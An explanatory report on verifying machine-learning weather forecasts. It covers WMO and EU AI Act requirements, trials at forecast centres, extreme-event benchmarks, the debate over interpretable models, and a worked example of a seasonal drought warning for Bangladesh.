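The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that coordinates national weather services, calls rigorous verification essential before services use AI products operationally (*Artificial intelligence*). Under its current position, human experts remain responsible for judging the output, and national services remain the authoritative source of public warnings. WMO's expert groups are still developing ways to compare machine-learning and physics-based models on skill, physical consistency, robustness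 and performance in different regions.

WMO has one instrument that could turn such methods into rules: its Integrated Processing and Prediction System, a global network of forecast centres. According to ECMWF's *Contributor checklist*, centres that join agree to supply defined sets of mandatory and recommended products, and a manual sets out the requirements. *Notification of the fourth session* (Saulo, 2026) puts amendments to that manual and a new strategy for the network on the agenda of a WMO commission for 23–27 November 2026. *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)* (Saulo, 2026) includes nothing on AI in its summary of the council's main decisions in June. WMO's full congress next meets in June 2027.

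The most detailed plan so far followed an October 2025 workshop of more than 200 experts. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes one problem they discussed, which is that developers now train many models on the same scores that centres use to judge them. A good score therefore partly shows that the training worked. Depending on which score was used, the model may have done well by smoothing its maps, or it may forecast too much rain.

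After the workshop, a project that compares weather models drew up a plan to test machine-learning and physics-based models on one shared dataset. The plan covers basic skill, physical consistency, extremes, tropical cyclones, explainability and regions that global studies often neglect, such as Africa and South Asia. It also aims to keep test data out of training. WMO wants the results to support future verification standards. In June 2026, the organisers of WMO's *Ver-AI Workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts* still described in-depth assessment of machine-learning models as "very incomplete".

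The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, ran a focus group on AI for natural disaster management. According to ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box*, the group's reports serve as guidelines for a set of example uses. ITU focus groups do preparatory work for standards but can't adopt them, so weather services don't have to follow the reports.

### What European law requires

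The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In a white paper written under contract for ECMWF, Mahendran and colleagues conclude that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. Their views are not official positions of ECMWF or the EU.

The text of the Act supports their conclusion better than their reason. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes neither weather forecasting nor public weather warnings. But it does include other work of national authorities, such as policing and border control, so a system is not exempt merely because it does a state's work. It also covers safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and systems that dispatch emergency services. A model whose forecasts a meteorologist reads before deciding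 on a warning seems to fall outside all of these uses, but a system that used the same forecasts to cut off a water supply or send out ambulances automatically could count as high-risk.

Mahendran and colleagues suggest that weather services consider the high-risk rules anyway, through voluntary codes of conduct. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system understand its limits, can detect malfunctions and can interpret its output correctly. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what helps them, so a service could follow the article without explaining every forecast. Overseers must also stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system and be able to disregard its output. Forecasters who accept more bad forecasts when they see an explanation would not meet this requirement.

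Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand, but it gives no numbers. A service can choose among well-established scores for forecast accuracy. Mahendran and colleagues point out that explanation quality has no standard, widely accepted metric, and that many studies still rely on anecdotes or personal judgement. When explanations disagree, an expert often has to decide which one is right. Methods that alter the inputs may show that humidity influenced a forecast, but they often can't show how the model represents a link between distant parts of the atmosphere.

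### Trials at the forecast centres

Each centre decides for itself when a model is ready. Centres usually run a new version alongside the old one on the same live data and compare the results before switching. The Met Office calls this trial a parallel suite, and ECMWF publishes a scorecard of the differences by variable, region and lead time. NOAA grades new systems on nine readiness levels. To reach the eighth, a finished system must have worked in the users' own setting, and the users must have received training and approved it.

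Such trials catch problems that a developer's tests can miss, as when ECMWF had to retrain the AIFS for its upgraded analyses. ECMWF also withholds a source of observations to see whether a model would cope if a satellite failed, and reports that the results can remain robust. Another test compares a model's "activity", roughly how much its forecasts vary, with that of the physics-based IFS, to catch forecasts that are too smooth.

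Smaller services can make similar comparisons. According to WMO, forecasters in a Malawi pilot project run a Norwegian machine-learning model on a packaged system from ECMWF and compare its forecasts with their existing ones. A local trial is especially useful there because models may perform worse in regions with few observations.

All these trials compare forecasts, so a model can pass them without anyone explaining any of its forecasts. A trial lasting a few months may also include no drought or record heat.

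### Testing on extreme events

To test a model on enough extremes, a centre has to use past events. ExtremeWeatherBench, which McGovern presented in *Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather*, is an open collection of high-impact events from 2020 to 2024, with data and code for scoring any model on them. Its developers chose events for their impact (a tropical cyclone, for example, had to make landfall) and their spread around the world. They aim for more than 30 events of each type, though some types don't have that many in five years.

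The benchmark scores models on what forecasters ask about. For a heatwave, this includes how far off the model was on the hottest day and the warmest night, how many days ahead it forecast the heat, and whether it got the duration right. The benchmark compares forecasts with weather station data for heat and recorded tracks for cyclones, and uses ERA5 only where ground observations are missing. McGovern warns that a comparison with ERA5 alone misses the true intensity of an event.

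Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana on 29 August 2021, shows why one event is too few. The table gives the distance between the forecast and actual landfalls.

| Forecast started | HRES (physics-based) | FourCastNet v2 | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August, 00:00 | 133 km | 33 km | 73 km |
| 28 August, 12:00 | 59 km | 33 km | 33 km |
| 29 August, 00:00 | 8 km | 8 km | 79 km |

In the first forecast, both machine-learning models beat HRES, and they also predicted the time of landfall more accurately, with errors of 5 and 6 hours compared with 13 for HRES. A day later, Pangu-Weather's predicted landfall was ten times as far off as that of HRES. Even with 30 storms, a model would have to beat its rival on at least 20 before luck became an unlikely explanation. If the two models were equally good, it would win that many about 5% of the time.

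The ranking of the models also depends on what is measured. For a band of moist air that reached land in December 2022, HRES forecast the landfall 9 days ahead, and GraphCast and Pangu-Weather 7.5 days ahead. But a week before landfall, GraphCast placed the band most accurately. The area where the forecast and actual bands overlapped, divided by the total area they covered, was 0.33 for GraphCast, 0.15 for HRES and 0.01 for Pangu-Weather.

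ExtremeWeatherBench can't replace scores over all days, because it includes only events that happened and so can reward models that forecast extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A newer model may have trained on some of the years from 2020 to 2024, so a service has to drop events from its training years before scoring it.

### Must the model be readable?

Passing such tests may not be enough for everyone. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. She argues mainly that if a post hoc explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which.

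Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. When the inputs are few and meaningful, many models fit the data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. In one of her examples, a short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as a commercial tool that can draw on more than a hundred factors. Gross errors can also go unnoticed in opaque models. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed results from an air-quality model that rated the air as good while smoke was making it dangerous.

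Mahendran and colleagues give the usual reply that linear models and decision trees can't represent anything as complex as the atmosphere. This is convincing for global forecasts a few days ahead. No readable machine-learning model comes close to the AIFS, so Rudin's condition doesn't rule the AIFS out.

Her argument is much stronger for seasonal forecasts. Materia and colleagues estimate that there are ten to a hundred times fewer independent training examples at long ranges than for daily weather. They also cite linear regressions that successfully forecast temperature extremes after their inputs were carefully filtered. With so few examples, a large network has little chance to outperform a simpler model, and a forecasting service can check whether it does by testing an interpretable model in the same trial. An interpretable model can still be wrong, though, and a regression's weights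 may mean little physically when its inputs vary together.

The strongest argument against requiring readable models is the history of physics-based ones, which are now so complex that even experts can't easily follow every forecast. They also represent some processes, such as those too small for the grid, with parameters that experts chose or tuned. Mahendran and colleagues note that these models gained acceptance through long use. By this argument, a verified record is enough for a machine-learning model too. It measures how often the forecasts were right, which is what a warning service most needs to know, and the forecasters in the NWS interviews valued it above attribution maps.

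Physics-based models have two advantages that machine-learning models lack. If a physics-based model forecasts too much rain, its developers can start by checking the terms that involve moisture. A centre can also run a new version over past decades and quickly obtain a long record for it. A machine-learning model has already trained on most of those years, so each new version starts with only a short record on years outside its training data. An explanation can't make up for that short record, because the model's response can be wrong even when the explanation describes it faithfully.

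Some people at the forecast centres and WMO want both explanation and verification. Michel Jean, president of WMO's infrastructure commission, called openness, transparency, traceability and interpretability foundational in *Infrastructure Perspective and Thoughts on AI* (2025). He linked trustworthy use to a clear understanding of a model's method, training data and performance. Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning expert at ECMWF, told ECMWF that explainability is one part of a diagnostic toolkit that also includes verification, and that a trusted body should make the final decision.

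The best reason to ask for both verification and a test of how the model responds is that they catch different faults. Verification shows how often a model has been wrong. A response test can reveal, before any forecast has failed, that the model has been right for a reason that won't last, such as a link between soil and heat that disappears when forest replaces farmland.

A critic would answer that developers can supply explanations without learning anything, because there is no accepted metric for testing an explanation map. ECMWF describes a study in *Nature Geoscience* that found explainable AI in 6.1% of geoscience papers and AI in 25.5%. In work on natural hazards, people prioritized explainability only when paying users or funders required it. A rule requiring explanations would therefore probably lead to more maps without making them more informative.

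The most defensible requirement seems to be a test that the explanation can fail, which a map alone does not provide. For example, the developers could write down how much a heat forecast should fall if the soil were wetter, then rerun the model with wetter soil and compare the results.

### Eight checks

The checks in the table come from published proposals. Where nobody has set a threshold, the service has to choose its own, and it should do so before seeing the results, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

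| Check | What to report | Who proposes it | Is there a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill against a reference forecast | Errors, hits and false alarms beside those of persistence and the long-run average | Ahnaf and Sarkar | Yes: beat persistence both in error and at detecting events |
| Tail calibration | Observed extremes per forecast extreme, over all days | Wessel and colleagues; Van Velthoven and colleagues | No; 1 is ideal |
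| Leakage control | Years used for training, for choosing the model and for testing | WMO | Yes: no overlap |
| Faithfulness | Change in the forecast after altering the highlighted inputs and rerunning the model | Bilodeau and colleagues; Bommer and colleagues | No; a random map scores 0 on Bommer and colleagues' scale |
| Stability across seeds | Explanations and skill from several training runs | Ahnaf and Sarkar | No |
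| Stability under shift | Skill and explanations on withheld regions, periods or extremes | Sun and colleagues for skill; Meyer and colleagues for explanations | No |
| Monitoring | Errors once outcomes arrive, and changes in attributions until then | Mougan and colleagues | Partly: a statistical test shows a change, but not whether it matters |
| Fallback to another model | The replacement, what triggers the switch, and the replacement's score on the same test | WMO, which wants AI to work alongside established systems | No |

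The two clear pass marks concern the forecast. None of the checks on explanations has one.

### Applying the checks to a seasonal drought warning

McGovern's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Weather* gives advance warning of drought, which lets farmers save crops and livestock, as its example of AI that provides timely, reliable and actionable information. Such warnings are urgently needed because, according to WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026), the current El Niño has brought devastating droughts and floods. Governments have declared emergencies, and UN agencies are using forecasts to prepare.

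If Bangladesh's weather service wanted to base warnings on the network that Ahnaf and Sarkar trained to forecast the 6-month drought index three months ahead, it would first have to decide whom the warnings are for. Materia and colleagues list separate indices for rainfall, river flow and soil moisture. A farmer and a dam operator may need different ones, and an explanation of the forecast for one index doesn't carry over to another.

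#### Whether the forecast is worth acting on

At this range, the network caught 56 of 156 drought months with 24 false alarms, while persistence caught 70 with 101. Which is better depends on what the service would do with a warning. Suppose that a measure such as handing out drought-tolerant seed costs C for one division and month, and prevents a loss L if a drought follows. A service that followed the network would have acted 80 times and gained 56L − 80C. Following persistence would have gained 70L − 171C. Acting in all 576 months of the test, without any forecast, would have gained 156L − 576C. With L set to 1, the gains are:

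| Cost as a share of the loss prevented | Act every month | Follow persistence | Follow the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 53 | 48 |
| 40% | −74 | 2 | 24 |
| 80% | −305 | −67 | −8 |

If the measure costs less than about 20% of the loss it prevents, the service does best to take it every month. Between about 20% and 70%, it does best to follow the network's forecasts. Above 70%, it should never take the measure on the basis of those forecasts. Persistence is never the best choice, so the network could be useful even though it catches fewer droughts.

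These limits are rough. Droughts occurred in 27% of the months tested, while an index of this kind should fall to −1 or lower in about 16% of months over the long run. With fewer droughts, acting every month would be worthwhile less often. The calculation also treats each month's loss as separate, although a drought that lasts six months may cause most of its damage at the end.

#### Calibration and leakage

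The network forecasts a single value of the index, so it has no probabilities to calibrate. If the developers added them, the service would need about 120 independent forecasts to tell a true 30% chance from a true 20% chance with reasonable confidence. The six test years provide far fewer, because the eight neighbouring divisions tend to be dry together.

Leakage is easy to introduce with a drought index because its values for neighbouring months are calculated from mostly the same rainfall. If developers picked test months at random, the training data would reflect most of the rainfall behind each test value. Ahnaf and Sarkar avoided this by testing only on later years. The service should still ask whether anyone used the test years to define normal rainfall or to choose among models.

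#### The explanation

The published explanations cover forecasts one month ahead, so the service would need new ones for three months ahead. At one month, rainfall ranked first in all five training runs. If the new explanations also ranked it first, the developers could test them by setting recent rainfall to normal, adjusting cloud and sunshine to match, and rerunning the network for the driest cases. The explanations would fail the test if the forecasts hardly changed.

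Five training runs are also few. An input with no real effect has a one in 16 chance of pushing the forecast in the same direction in all five runs, but would have only a one in 512 chance of doing so in ten. A network this small takes little compute to train, so the service can easily ask for ten runs.

An explanation may also leave out a cause the public is asking about. If ocean temperatures aren't among the model's inputs, El Niño can't appear in the explanation, however much it contributed to a drought. An official who reads the ranking of inputs on television could give the impression that El Niño played no part.

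#### A year outside the record

The check for data shift is the hardest to pass in 2026. In October, WMO's *El Niño puts humanitarian weather services in the spotlight* (2026) warned that this El Niño could be off the monitoring charts of the past four decades. A network trained on data through 2018 may have seen nothing comparable. Its developers could test for this as Sun and colleagues did for cyclones, by removing the driest years from the training data and then forecasting them. If the network underestimated those droughts, the service would know not to rely on it in a year like this one.

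Monitoring would help only slowly, because the outcome of each monthly forecast arrives three months later. The service should compare the forecasts with rain gauges as well as ERA5, because the 6-month network's lead over persistence shrank when Ahnaf and Sarkar scored it against stations. Changes in the attributions could provide an earlier alarm, but each division gets only 12 forecasts a year.

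The service therefore needs a fallback that it has scored on the same test years. The obvious choice is a physics-based seasonal forecast, followed by the long-run frequency of drought. The service should write down in advance when forecasters must stop using the network, for example when the Pacific is warmer than in any training year or when rainfall data are missing. There are also few past cases like 2026 for tuning the physics-based model, and its tuned parameters may fit them badly. But its equations for motion and heat don't depend on whether such a year has occurred before.
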